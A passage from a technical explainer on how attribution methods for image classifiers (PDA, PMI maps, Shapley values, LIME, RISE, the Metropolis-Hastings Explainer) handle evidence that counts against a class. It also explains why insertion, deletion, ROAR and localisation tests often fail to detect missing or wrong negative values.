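The replacements also have to look realistic. PDA draws them from a Gaussian distribution, and Yi and colleagues show that the results look artificial. They say this is why a PDA map of a hockey puck assigns too much importance to the background. Their generator, PatchSampler, is a neural network trained on ImageNet to predict pixel values. On 5,000 images, maps made with PatchSampler did better on the deletion test than maps made with the Gaussian or with black, noise or the patch's average colour. This supports using more realistic replacements, although the deletion test mainly checks the positive part of a map.

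### Measuring the change

Occlusion usually subtracts one probability from the other. PDA subtracts the log-odds, a difference known as the weight of evidence. If $p$ is the probability with the patch and $p'$ the probability without it,

$$W = \log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

For example, if the probability is 0.8 with the patch and 0.9 without it, the odds are 4 and 9, and the patch contributes $\log_2 4 - \log_2 9 = -1.17$ bits. One bit is a factor of two in the odds.

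Yi and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead, which compares the probabilities themselves:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log_2\frac{p}{p'}$$

The three measures always agree on the sign, because each of them is negative exactly when $p$ is smaller than $p'$. They can disagree greatly on the size:

| Probability with the patch | Probability without it | Difference | PMI (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
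|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.58 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.17 | −1.17 |
| 0.9805 | 0.9900 | −0.0095 | −0.01 | −0.98 |

PMI makes negative evidence look weak next to positive evidence when the classifier is confident. No removal can raise a probability above 1, so if the class has a probability of 0.8, the lowest possible PMI is $\log_2 0.8 = -0.32$ bits. A patch whose removal lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1 gets +3 bits. On a colour scale that covers both, even the strongest possible negative evidence would be very pale blue. The weight of evidence has no such limit, but it can make a negligible change in probability look important, as in the last row.

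### Mutual information maps and their removal test

To make a PMI map, Yi and colleagues compute the PMI of every patch, then give each pixel the average PMI of the patches that contain it. This works for any class, which helps when the classifier is wrong. In one example, the network VGG19 classified a photograph of an ox as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The map for "ox" shows the face as positive and the horns as negative, while the map for "hartebeest" shows the horns as positive. They attribute this to the training data, in which every hartebeest has horns but some oxen don't.

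In another photograph, of a bell cote (a small structure that houses a bell), the bell supports the class and a clock counts against it. The clock supports another class, "analog clock". However, a region that supports one class does not always count against a competing class. The face of a snow leopard, for instance, supports both "snow leopard" and "tiger".

They also tested the negative regions directly by gradually removing the negative evidence from ImageNet test images. The probability of the most likely class rose on average. They plot this rise but don't state its size in the text. They conclude that the negative evidence "is indeed negative".

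The result supports their conclusion, but the test is partly circular. A patch is negative in a PMI map because replacing it raised the probability, so we would expect removing several such patches to raise it too. The test is still informative, because effects measured one patch at a time could have disappeared or reversed when several patches were missing. But Yi and colleagues don't describe a comparison with randomly chosen patches or with the negative part of another method's map, so the test can't show whether PMI maps are better at finding negative evidence.

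(They also propose an "information gain" map, which averages a patch's PMI over all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This average can't be negative. It shows where the classifier got its information but not which class the information favoured.)

### When removing one part changes nothing

Removing one part at a time can miss negative evidence completely, as with the two zebras in the previous section. Suppose the score for "elephant" is 4 when the elephant is alone and 2 when a zebra, an ox or both are also present. In a photograph with all three animals, removing only the zebra or only the ox leaves the score at 2. Occlusion therefore gives the zebra and the ox 0 each, although together they lower the score by 2.

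Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, call this problem saturation and show that it occurs in real classifiers. They took a photograph of two zebras, removed either a head or one of two parts of the body, and ran five networks on the edited images. With AlexNet and Inception V3, the probability of "zebra" stayed at 0.9999 throughout. With DenseNet, it fell from 0.9805 to 0.9711 without the head, but rose to 0.9900 and 0.9873 without the parts of the body. The rise to 0.9900 is the last row of the table above, so PDA would score that part of the zebra at −0.98 bits, as evidence against "zebra". Using the logit instead of the probability didn't always solve the problem.

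Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid the zeros for the zebra and the ox by averaging each region's effect over every possible order of adding the regions. If the zebra is added before the ox, it lowers the score from 4 to 2. If it is added after the ox, it changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average of −2 and 0, which is −1. The ox also gets −1, and the two values add up to −2, the change in the score when both animals are added.

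In general, let $N$ be the set of $n$ regions and $S(T)$ the score of an image that shows only the regions in $T$. The Shapley value of region $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[S(T \cup \{i\}) - S(T)\big]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding region $i$ to the regions in $T$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those regions come before $i$. Two animals require only four versions of the image, but 196 patches require $2^{196}$, or about $10^{59}$, so in practice one has to estimate the values from a sample.

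A pixel's Shapley value can have a different sign from the effect of removing that pixel. In the previous section's example with the score $x_1 - 1.5x_1x_2$, removing the first pixel from the full picture gave it a value of −0.5. Its Shapley value is +0.25, the average of that −0.5 and the +1 it gets when the other pixel is already missing. With photographs, many of the images in the average have most of their content missing, and the classifier may not have been trained on anything like them.

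### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's 2017 framework, applies Shapley values to the features of a prediction. Kernel SHAP, its version for classifiers whose internals are hidden, estimates these values by regression. Gu and Tresp consider it too computationally demanding for high-resolution images. People therefore usually divide the image into superpixels, connected areas of similar colour, and compute one value for each. The maps look blocky, but superpixels can help reveal negative evidence, because removing a single one can remove most of an animal that belongs to a competing class.

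LIME, an earlier method, also uses superpixels and regression:

1. It hides random sets of superpixels and runs the classifier on each altered image.
2. It gives more weight to the altered images that are closer to the original.
3. It fits a linear formula $S \approx a + \sum_i b_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

A negative coefficient $b_i$ means that the score tends to be lower when the superpixel is visible. With the elephant always visible and the zebra and ox each hidden or shown, the score is 4 when both are hidden and 2 in the other three cases. If all four images have the same weight, the zebra and ox each get a coefficient of −1, the same as their Shapley values.

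LIME's weighting changes this result. The coefficients become −0.67 if each hidden animal halves an image's weight, and −0.18 if each hidden animal divides it by ten. The more weight LIME gives to images close to the original, the closer it comes to removing one region at a time, and the weaker the negative evidence becomes. Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values, so it gives −1.

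Gu and Tresp also found LIME's explanations inconsistent and listed the randomly altered images as one possible cause. A coefficient close to zero could easily change sign from one run to the next, so it is worth repeating LIME several times with different random masks and keeping a blue region only if its coefficient stays negative.

### RISE and the missing subtraction

RISE also hides random parts of the image, but averages the scores without a regression. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected score over all the random masks $M$ that leave the pixel visible:

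$$I(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big]$$

Here $x \odot M$ is the masked image and $f$ is the class probability. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) explains the idea that a pixel contributes positively if the confidence stays high while the pixel is visible. But an average of probabilities can't be negative, so a pixel that lowers the confidence still gets a positive score, only smaller than a neutral pixel's.

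To restore the sign, subtract the average score of the masks that hide the pixel:

$$D(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid M(\lambda) = 0\big]$$

Suppose the average probability of "elephant" is 0.30 when a zebra pixel is visible and 0.40 when it is hidden. RISE gives the pixel 0.30, while subtracting the hidden average from the visible one gives −0.10. For a neutral grass pixel, both averages might be 0.35, so RISE gives 0.35 and the difference is 0.

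The subtraction requires no further runs of the classifier. If every mask shows each pixel with probability $q$, and $\bar f$ is the average score over all masks, then

$$D(\lambda) = \frac{I(\lambda) - \bar f}{1-q}$$

In the example, $\bar f$ is 0.35 and $q$ is 0.5, which again gives −0.05/0.5 = −0.10. So an existing RISE map only needs the average score subtracted from every pixel to acquire signs, as long as nobody has rescaled it. (RISE enlarges coarse masks smoothly, so some pixels are partly visible. The subtraction still gives the correct sign, because the result is negative exactly when the score tends to fall as the pixel becomes more visible.)

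The next table compares the methods on three imaginary classifiers. All of them give the elephant a score of 4 when it is alone and 2 when the zebra and the ox are both present, but their scores differ when only one of the two is present. Each entry is the value for the zebra, and the ox gets the same value. LIME halves a sample's weight for each hidden animal, and RISE hides each animal with probability 0.5.

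| Score with only one rival present | Occlusion | Shapley value | LIME | RISE | RISE after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (either rival is enough) | 0 | −1 | −0.67 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 (each rival subtracts 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| 4 (only both together matter) | −2 | −1 | −1.33 | 3 | −1 |

Occlusion misses the negative evidence in the first row and counts it twice in the last, where the occlusion values add up to −4. Shapley values always add up to the correct −2, but they are the same for all three classifiers. Using both methods is therefore more informative than using either alone. If the zebra has a negative Shapley value but removing it alone changes nothing, another part of the image is probably having the same effect. Removing both together would test this.

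Random sampling makes every value from RISE's subtraction slightly uncertain, so neutral pixels will rarely get exactly zero. With 4,000 masks, half of which show a given pixel, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the scores, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006. Values between roughly −0.013 and +0.013 are then compatible with no effect. This uncertainty is easy to miss without the subtraction, because the map then has no zero that means "neutral".

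The masks also hide parts of the elephant. When they hide so much that the probability of "elephant" is already close to zero, a visible zebra can hardly lower it. Averaging over many such images makes the zebra look less harmful than it is in the full photograph. Using the log-odds as the score would reduce this problem, because the log-odds can keep falling when the probability is near zero. The log-odds may themselves be negative, so interpreting the sign would still require the subtraction.

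### Showing one patch at a time

Gu and Tresp respond to saturation by reversing the experiment. Their contextual version of PDA crops one patch, enlarges it to the size of a full image and classifies it alone. The score of the full image minus the score of patch $j$ measures what all the other patches contribute. The method divides this difference equally among them, and each patch adds up the shares it receives. With $n$ patches that don't overlap, the result for patch $i$ is

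$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big[f(x) - f(x_j)\big]$$

In their example, three features have values 1, 1 and 0, and the classifier's output is the largest of them. Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so ordinary PDA gives 0 to all three. The contextual version scores each feature alone, which gives 1, 1 and 0. Its final values are 0.5 for each of the two features that support the prediction and 0 for the third.

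Gu and Tresp also compared the negative parts of the maps from LIME, ordinary PDA and contextual PDA. Ordinary PDA marked parts of the target object as negative, while LIME and contextual PDA marked distracting regions around it. Gu and Tresp regard the ordinary PDA result as an error, which they attribute to the unrealistic images the method produces when it replaces patches.

They judged this by looking at a few example maps, but negative evidence on the target object isn't necessarily an error, as the horns in the ox photograph may show. DenseNet's probability for "zebra" also rose when part of a zebra was missing, although a change of 0.0095 may be an effect of the removal itself and is weak evidence about zebras. Deciding whether PDA was wrong would require removing the blue regions in several ways and checking whether the score consistently rises.

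The formula for contextual PDA also makes surrounding regions likely to be negative. It equals the score of the full image minus the average score of all the other patches, each shown alone. Suppose an image with three patches scores 0.6. Two of the patches show an elephant and score 0.9 each when shown alone, and the third scores 0.1. The elephant patches get 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 each, and the third gets 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The third patch could be a zebra that lowers the full image's score or a piece of sky that has no effect on it, because the classifier is unlikely to recognise an elephant in either, and it would get −0.3 in both cases. If the full image had scored 0.95 instead, the same patch would get +0.05.

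Gu and Tresp acknowledge that irrelevant features receive similar negative values. A negative value in a contextual map therefore indicates that the patch alone doesn't look like the target, which is a weaker claim than saying the patch lowers the score. The method is more useful for finding supporting evidence that ordinary PDA misses because of saturation.

Contextual PDA is also much faster, taking about 43 seconds per image for VGG16 on one graphics processor, compared with 5 minutes for LIME and 87 minutes for ordinary PDA. However, it needs a classifier that can recognise enlarged fragments, and Gu and Tresp advise against using it for networks trained on centred objects such as handwritten digits.

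### The Metropolis-Hastings Explainer

*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer (MHE), which searches for parts of an image that give the same class score as the whole image. Most other methods that use masks search for parts that keep the score high. If a photograph has a probability of 0.51 for "elephant", MHE treats a mask that raises it to 0.91 as no better than one that lowers it to 0.11. To match the original score, the visible parts may have to include some that lower it.

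The name comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a large set of possibilities by moving step by step from one to the next. By default, the masks are grids of 8 × 8 cells, each visible or hidden. The supplement to *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* describes the procedure, which works as follows:

1. Start with a random mask.
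2. Propose a new mask by changing some cells of the current one. The proposal adapts to the current mask, so the search moves quickly away from masks that change the prediction a lot.
3. Run the classifier on the new masked image and compute the distance $d$ between its prediction and the prediction for the original.
4. Accept the new mask with the probability below, but only if its distance is less than a threshold $\varepsilon$, normally 0.1. Otherwise keep the current mask.
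5. Repeat this 4,000 times, ignoring an initial warm-up period.
6. Multiply each accepted mask by the class probability that it gives, and add up the results.

For a move from mask $i$ to mask $j$, the acceptance probability is

$$\alpha(i,j) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-d_j}\,Q(j,i)}{e^{-d_i}\,Q(i,j)}\right)$$

where $Q(i,j)$ is the probability of proposing mask $j$ from mask $i$. The ratio of the two $Q$ terms corrects for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than the other. The exponentials favour masks that reproduce the original prediction more closely, though only slightly. If the current distance is 0.02 and the new one is 0.08, their ratio is $e^{-0.06}$, or 0.94. Most of the selection must therefore come from the threshold and from the way the method proposes masks. When two masks are otherwise equally good, MHE prefers the one that shows a smaller area.

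To see what happens to negative evidence, take Classifier A from the first section, which gives "elephant" a probability of 0.51 with the zebra visible and 0.91 with it covered. A mask that shows the elephant and hides the zebra changes the prediction by far more than 0.1, so MHE rejects it. It accepts masks that show both animals. Suppose it accepts four such masks, two of which also show a patch of grass, and all four give a probability of about 0.51. The sums are then

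| Region | Accepted masks that show it | Value in the MHE map | Effect on the probability of "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 4 | 2.04 | Raises it |
| Zebra | 4 | 2.04 | Lowers it |
| Grass | 2 | 1.02 | None |

MHE gives the zebra the same value as the elephant, because both are needed to reproduce the original confidence. Every term in the sum is a mask of zeros and ones multiplied by a probability, so no value can be negative, and MHE includes negative evidence without marking it as negative. RISE would tend to give the zebra a lower value than the grass, since its masks score higher on average when they hide the zebra. The zebra could therefore be one of the brightest regions in the MHE map and one of the darkest in the RISE map, although neither map would have negative values.

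Subtracting an average, as with RISE, doesn't work for the accepted masks. MHE has already rejected the masks that would have shown how much the score rises without the zebra, so the remaining scores are all similar. One could save the rejected masks and their scores, and fit a regression like LIME's to all the masks. But the search doesn't choose masks independently, so some cells may nearly always appear together, in which case the regression couldn't reliably separate their effects.

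The supplement itself warns that some negative regions can get scores similar to those of positive ones. It divides the finished maps, scaled from 0 to 1, into ranges and tests which kind of evidence dominates in each. In MHE's maps, negative contributions dominate from 0.1 to 0.2 and positive ones from 0.2 to 0.6, and from 0.6 to 1 the two are comparably important. So one can't find the negative evidence by looking only at the faint regions. (The PNN measure, a test of positive, negative and neutral regions that accompanies the method, assigns regions to these categories by their position on the scale.)

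MHE comes closer than RISE to its own goal. On VOC photographs with ResNet50, applying the finished map to the image changed the class probability by 0.146 on average, compared with 0.250 for RISE. The gap was similar for VGG16 and the transformer DINO, but much smaller for CLIP, a model trained on images and text (0.071 against 0.079). A close match in confidence doesn't prove that MHE found the right regions, because different combinations of helpful and harmful parts can give the same probability.

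According to the supplement, a threshold $\varepsilon$ above 0.3 makes the maps less faithful to the original confidence, and one below 0.05 makes acceptable masks hard to find. A higher threshold lets in masks that raise the probability well above its original value. These masks count more in the final sum, which shifts the map towards positive evidence.

One variant, MHE-e, drops the comparison with the original prediction and searches for masks that give a high class probability, in order to focus on positive evidence. Another, MHE-pro, starts with a coarse grid and uses each result to guide the search on a finer one, but neither variant produces signed values.

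MHE takes an average of 61.5 seconds per image on a V100 graphics processor, and Grad-CAM takes 0.116 seconds. RISE takes 50.8 seconds if it processes one mask at a time but 4.2 seconds with batches of 100. MHE can't use batches in the same way because each proposal depends on the mask before it. Testing several proposals at once, as suggested in the supplement, should reduce the time considerably.

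According to the supplement, some images may have no negative regions, and a negative region need not show a recognisable object, since the model may respond to texture. To find out which regions in an MHE map are negative, a user can hide each bright region separately and check whether the log-odds of the class rise. This takes one more run of the classifier per region, or one per sample if a generator fills the gap. If hiding one region has no effect, it is worth hiding it together with each of the others, in case either of two regions is enough on its own to hold the score down.

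## Why insertion, deletion and localisation tests miss negative pixels

Papers that introduce an attribution method usually report its scores on insertion, deletion or localisation tests. A map can do well on all of these even if its negative values are wrong or missing.

### Five patches in the insertion test

Suppose an image consists of five patches and the classifier chooses between two classes. The target's logit, measured relative to the other class, is 0 for the baseline image. Adding the patches changes it by +3, +1, 0, 0 and −2, so the full image has a logit of 2 and a target probability of 0.881. The patches don't interact, so these changes are the correct signed map.

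The insertion test adds the patches in that order. The probability starts at 0.500, rises to 0.953 and then 0.982, stays there while the two neutral patches go in, and falls to 0.881 with the last patch. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is

$$\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{0.500}{2} + 0.953 + 3 \times 0.982 + \frac{0.881}{2}\right) = 0.918$$

Clipping the map at zero leaves the last three patches tied, so the −2 patch goes in third, fourth or fifth. The corresponding areas are 0.877, 0.898 and 0.918, with an average of 0.898. With absolute values, the patch goes in second and the area is 0.827. The table also includes three other maps and the corresponding deletion scores.

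| Map | Values for the five patches | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signed map | +3, +1, 0, 0, −2 | 0.918 | 0.263 |
| Neutral patches marked as negative | +3, +1, −1, −1, −2 | 0.918 | 0.263 |
| Correct map with 3 added to every value | +6, +4, +3, +3, +1 | 0.918 | 0.263 |
| Clipped at zero | 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.898 | 0.340 |
| Helpful patches swapped, signs correct | +1, +3, 0, 0, −2 | 0.874 | 0.356 |
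| Absolute values | 3, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0.827 | 0.538 |

Clipping and taking absolute values both worsen the scores, so the tests penalise some sign errors. But a map that wrongly marks both neutral patches as negative scores the same as the correct map, and so does a map with no negative values.

### Order, position and saturation

The insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order of the pixel values, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn to Rank*. Any change that preserves the order leaves the scores unchanged, even one that makes every value positive. A RISE map therefore gets the same scores before and after the subtraction that restores its signs.

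Schinagl and colleagues use this property to train a network whose maps score well on insertion and deletion. During training, they match the map's values to evenly spaced targets, which for five patches would be 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The −2 patch would have the target 0.2, and no target marks the boundary between helpful and harmful patches. Optimising a method for these tests therefore does not push it to produce negative values.

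The insertion score also depends on where in the order a mistake falls. In a good map, the negative patches go in last, so they affect only the end of the insertion curve, while a mistake among the most helpful patches lowers the curve from the start. In the table, swapping the two helpful patches lowers the score more than clipping all the negative evidence. Someone choosing between those two maps by insertion score would choose the clipped one, which has no negative values.

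After clipping, random tie-breaking puts the −2 patch ahead of half the neutral patches on average. The neutral patches make up 40% of the image, so the fall from 0.982 to 0.881 comes too early by 20% of the curve's length. This reduces the area under the curve by 0.2 × 0.101 = 0.020.

That fall is much smaller when the classifier is confident. If the first patch adds +9 instead of +3, the full image has a logit of 8, and removing the −2 patch raises the probability by only 0.0003. The correct, clipped and absolute-value maps then all have an insertion score of 0.950. The negative patch still lowers the logit by 2, but the probability is so close to 1 that it barely changes.

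Deletion has the same problem when the probability is near 0. The two-class example makes deletion look unusually sensitive to signs, because the baseline image there has a probability of 0.5. With 1,000 equally likely classes, the baseline probability is 0.001. A −2 patch that remains until the end keeps the probability at about 0.00014, so removing it adds only 0.0009.

Using the logit for the curve would avoid saturation in this example. The areas for the correct and clipped maps would then differ by 0.4, whether the first patch adds 3 or 9. With more than two classes, the log-odds would serve the same purpose. The test would still use only the order of the map's values, so adding 3 to every value in the correct map would still leave the area unchanged.

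### A peak above the end of the curve

The curve contains more information about negative evidence than its area. In the example, the probability in the insertion test peaks at 0.982 and ends at 0.881, so adding some part of the image must have lowered it. In the deletion test, the corresponding sign is a curve that dips below its final value, here to 0.119 before ending at 0.500. Publishing the curves as well as their areas would let readers look for both signs.

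Such a peak can also come from the baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that networks confidently predict classes for most images that consist entirely of baseline content. Suppose each grey baseline square adds 0.5 to the target's logit, and the image has patches of +3, +1, 0, 0 and 0. The logit starts at 2.5, climbs to 5.5 after the two helpful patches are inserted, and falls to 4 as the neutral patches replace the remaining grey squares. The curve ends below its peak only because the grey squares had raised the logit. Repeating the test with a different baseline would help distinguish this effect from real negative evidence.

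### Removing the least important patches first

A common addition to these tests removes the patches with the lowest values first. It is called negative perturbation, LeRF (least relevant first) or LIF (least important first). People usually expect a good map to keep the curve flat for as long as possible. *Supplementary Materials for Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, for example, describes a good map as one that maintains the model's accuracy while the test removes unrelated pixels. Removing a neutral patch meets that expectation as well as removing a negative one, even though removing patches that count against the class should raise the score.

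(The supplement also states that lower areas are better for this test, which contradicts its own description. A curve that stays high has a large area, so anyone comparing published tables should check which direction counts as better.)

If both tests use the same baseline, removing the lowest-ranked patches first produces the same images as inserting the highest-ranked ones first, in reverse order. If both also measure probability over the full range, the areas under their curves are identical and the tests have the same faults. The supplement measures the area only from 10% to 90% of pixels removed, which omits the first tenth of the curve, where the most negative pixels would be removed.

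Measuring accuracy instead of probability hides even more. If the classifier is already right about an image, its accuracy on that image is 1 and can't rise. In the five-patch example, the classifier is right whenever the logit is above zero. Removing the lowest values first gives these logits:

| Map | Logits, from the full image to the baseline | Correct until the last patch goes? |
|---|---|---|
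| Correct signed map | 2, 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | Yes |
| Clipped at zero, one possible order | 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 0 | Yes |
| Absolute values | 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 0 | Yes |

All three maps get the same accuracy curve, although removing the −2 patch doubles the logit in the first row. Misclassified images are more useful. If the correct class has patches of +1, 0, 0, 0 and −2, its logit is −1, and removing the negative patch first corrects the prediction, while removing a neutral one first doesn't. But the classifier gets most images in a typical test set right, so averaging over the whole set dilutes this effect.

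Two other measures in the supplement multiply the image by the map and compare the class's confidence before and after, $Y$ and $O$. The average drop is the mean of

$$\frac{\max(0,\, Y - O)}{Y}$$

and counts any rise in confidence as zero. If hiding a zebra raises the confidence in "elephant" from 0.51 to 0.91, the image contributes exactly as much as one whose confidence stays at 0.51. The companion measure, the percentage of images whose confidence rises, does reward hiding the zebra. However, it gives the same credit for a rise from 0.51 to 0.52, and the same credit again if the rise comes from hiding a distracting background. Neither measure suits a signed map as it stands, because multiplying a pixel by a negative number doesn't hide it. A pixel with brightness 0.8 and a map value of −0.5 would become −0.4, which is not a valid brightness, so people have to clip or rescale the map first.

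### The baseline can change the ranking of methods

Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the deletion test. They replaced pixels with noise, a single value, local averages, shuffled pixels or content that partly preserved the image's frequencies. The methods' rankings on the deletion test varied greatly with the replacement, so researchers could make their own method look better by choosing a replacement that favoured it.

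They also show that the problem occurs even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes the score by $-w_i x_i$. The best deletion order therefore depends on the product of gradient and input, and they prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE are all optimal. If "removing" a pixel instead means adding random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is $+0.5w_i$, which doesn't depend on the pixel's brightness. In that case, the optimal methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

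Changing the baseline can reverse a pixel's sign, as in the earlier examples, and so change its place in the deletion order. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8 and a weight of −2. Turning it black raises the score by 1.6, so it is negative evidence relative to black and should come last in the deletion order. Adding the noise, which only ever brightens a pixel, lowers the score by 1 on average. The score then drops fastest when the pixels with the most negative gradients come first, so this pixel should come early. A map that is correct for black can therefore do badly when tested with noise, and its negative values will seem to be at fault.

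Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this a sign of reliability. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data, which they judged by comparing the network's internal features for each image with those for the nearest training image. They think insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data. Part of the 80% probably comes from the curve's shape, because a good insertion curve rises early and most of its area has to come from incomplete images.

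Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from a few early steps with more realistic images. That makes deletion more trustworthy for positive evidence, but deletion removes negative patches near the end, when little of the photograph remains. Insertion also leaves these patches until near the end, but by then the picture is nearly complete, so the end of an insertion curve is probably the best place in either test to look for negative evidence, even though it contributes little to the ranking of methods.

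A better baseline would remove information without producing an image unlike those the network was trained on. None of the 11 baselines did both well. Picard and colleagues propose an image optimised so that the inputs to the network's last layer are close to zero, which gave a better compromise between the two. They also tested SRG, a score that combines removal in both orders and was meant to make rankings less dependent on the baseline, but it didn't entirely solve the problem.

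### Filling the gaps with generated content

Picard and colleagues object that a generator, which replaces missing pixels with plausible ones, may restore the evidence that the test is meant to remove. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator that fills in the background will produce more snow. Likewise, if a zebra's stripes count against the predicted class and the test removes some of them, a generator that draws new stripes would restore that negative evidence.

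FUD, the test that Zhu et al. propose in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, tries to prevent this. Zhu et al. fill the missing pixels with noise, then let a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, turn them into a realistic picture. The visible pixels stay fixed. In the missing area, each step follows

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) - \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $y$ is the class that the map explains. The first term makes the picture more realistic and the second steers it away from class $y$, so that the generator doesn't add new evidence for the class. The steering starts only after the picture has become fairly realistic, because the classifier's gradients are unreliable on noise.

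Images produced by FUD are harder to distinguish from ordinary photographs than those produced by insertion and deletion. With ResNet-50, a detector of unusual images had an AUROC of 0.686 for FUD images and 0.897 for insertion and deletion images, where 0.5 is chance. FUD takes a few seconds per image for each level of masking.

But the steering is a problem for negative evidence. When FUD replaces the zebra in a photograph explained as "elephant", the second term pushes the replacement towards content that lowers the probability of "elephant", which could even be another zebra. Removing negative evidence should raise that probability, but the rise may then disappear. Zhu et al. don't test this case. They keep only the features that a map ranks as important and track the classifier's confidence, partly because the steering would make a test of the unimportant features unstable.

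They also treat rising confidence during removal as a sign of an unreliable test. They measure this with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of steps and equals 1 if the confidence falls at every step. With integrated gradients and ResNet-50, $\tau$ was 0.22 for insertion and deletion and 0.69 for FUD, which they interpret as an improvement.

The five-patch example shows the problem with requiring a steady fall. Removing the lowest patches first gives logits of 2, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0. Of the 15 pairs of steps, 8 fall, 4 rise and 3 are tied, so $\tau$ is (8 − 4)/15 = 0.27. A map that wrongly ranks the −2 patch highest gives 2, 2, 2, 1, −2 and 0. Here 11 pairs fall and one rises, so $\tau$ is 0.67. The wrong map looks more reliable because its ranking delays the removal of the negative patch. Removing the highest patches first gives the same two values of $\tau$. Some of the rises that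 FUD eliminates are surely artefacts of black squares, but a high $\tau$ doesn't show that all of them are.

### Retraining and the sign issue

Another response to unrealistic images is to retrain the network on them. ROAR (remove and retrain) takes a map for every image in a dataset, removes the highest-ranked pixels, trains a new network on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If the maps rank the important pixels highest, the new network should have low accuracy. In the original ROAR experiments, many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

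Cai and colleagues attribute much of this result to negative values, which they call the "sign issue". ROAR removes the highest values first, so pixels with strongly negative values remain until the end, even though they often contain a lot of information about the image. If ROAR removes four of the five patches in the earlier example, only the −2 patch remains.

They prove that the pixels ROAR leaves behind can become more informative than before. Suppose only zebras and elephants ever appear in dry grass, and of every 100 such photographs 80 show zebras and 20 show elephants. The grass counts for "zebra" and against "elephant". ROAR removes it from the zebra photographs, where its value is positive, and leaves it in the elephant photographs, where its value is negative. Grass now appears only with elephants, up from 20% of the time, and the retrained network can use it to identify them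 with certainty. ROAR then gives the maps a poor score although their signs were correct.

Cai and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One, written |ROAR|, removes pixels in order of absolute value. The other, KEAR (keep and retrain), keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so high accuracy is good. With one of the five patches left, the three tests differ as follows:

| Test | Patch that remains | Accuracy expected from good maps |
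|---|---|---|
| ROAR | −2 | Low |
| \|ROAR\| | One of the neutral patches | Low |
| KEAR | +3 | High |

Cai and colleagues compared the tests using integrated gradients, with 90% of the pixels removed. They report that accuracy was over 20% higher with KEAR than with ROAR, even though the remaining pixels looked much alike to a human. Accuracy with |ROAR| was the lowest of the three, 6% below random removal. ROAR and |ROAR| use the same maps and differ only in how they treat negative values, so the lower accuracy with |ROAR| is fairly direct evidence that the negative pixels contained useful information.

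Cai and colleagues also tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on three collections of small images, using a different network for each collection and repeating each test five times. Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than random removal, and their ranking changed between collections. When they kept the highest-ranked pixels instead, integrated gradients came first every time. They had expected this because integrated gradients compares each pixel with a baseline. The consistency is encouraging, although matching an expectation is weaker evidence than matching a known answer. The sign issue probably explains only part of the results for plain gradients, since their signs don't show whether a pixel's presence helps.

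ROAR can thus score a map of absolute values higher than the signed map it came from, because taking absolute values moves the harmful pixels up the order. |ROAR| and KEAR avoid this penalty, but neither tests whether the negative values are correct. Reversing the sign of every value would leave the |ROAR| score unchanged. KEAR usually removes the negative pixels, and it makes no difference whether they counted against the class or had no effect.

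Cai and colleagues also developed faster versions that keep the original network and adjust only its final classification stage. With 10% of the data and 10% of the usual training passes, these versions are about 100 times as fast as KEAR. They also stay closer to the original model, since a fully retrained network may rely on features that the original did not use.

They used these versions to test maps for ImageNet. Integrated gradients did hardly better than random on the transformer SwinT. One possible reason they give is that effects can cancel along the path from baseline to image. Their example is the score $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, where integrated gradients assigns zero to both inputs. Yet removing either input raises the score from 0 to 1, so each is negative evidence by the removal test. A retraining test can show that something is wrong with such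 a map, but not that the map has missed negative evidence.

### Localisation measures that count only positive values

Localisation tests check whether a map highlights the right object. The pointing game uses only the location of the highest value, so the other values, including negative ones, don't affect the result. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that Quantus, a software library for testing attribution maps, counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the maximum lies on the object. Clipping a map that has only negative values leaves it blank, and a blank map always scores a hit under this rule because all its pixels are tied.

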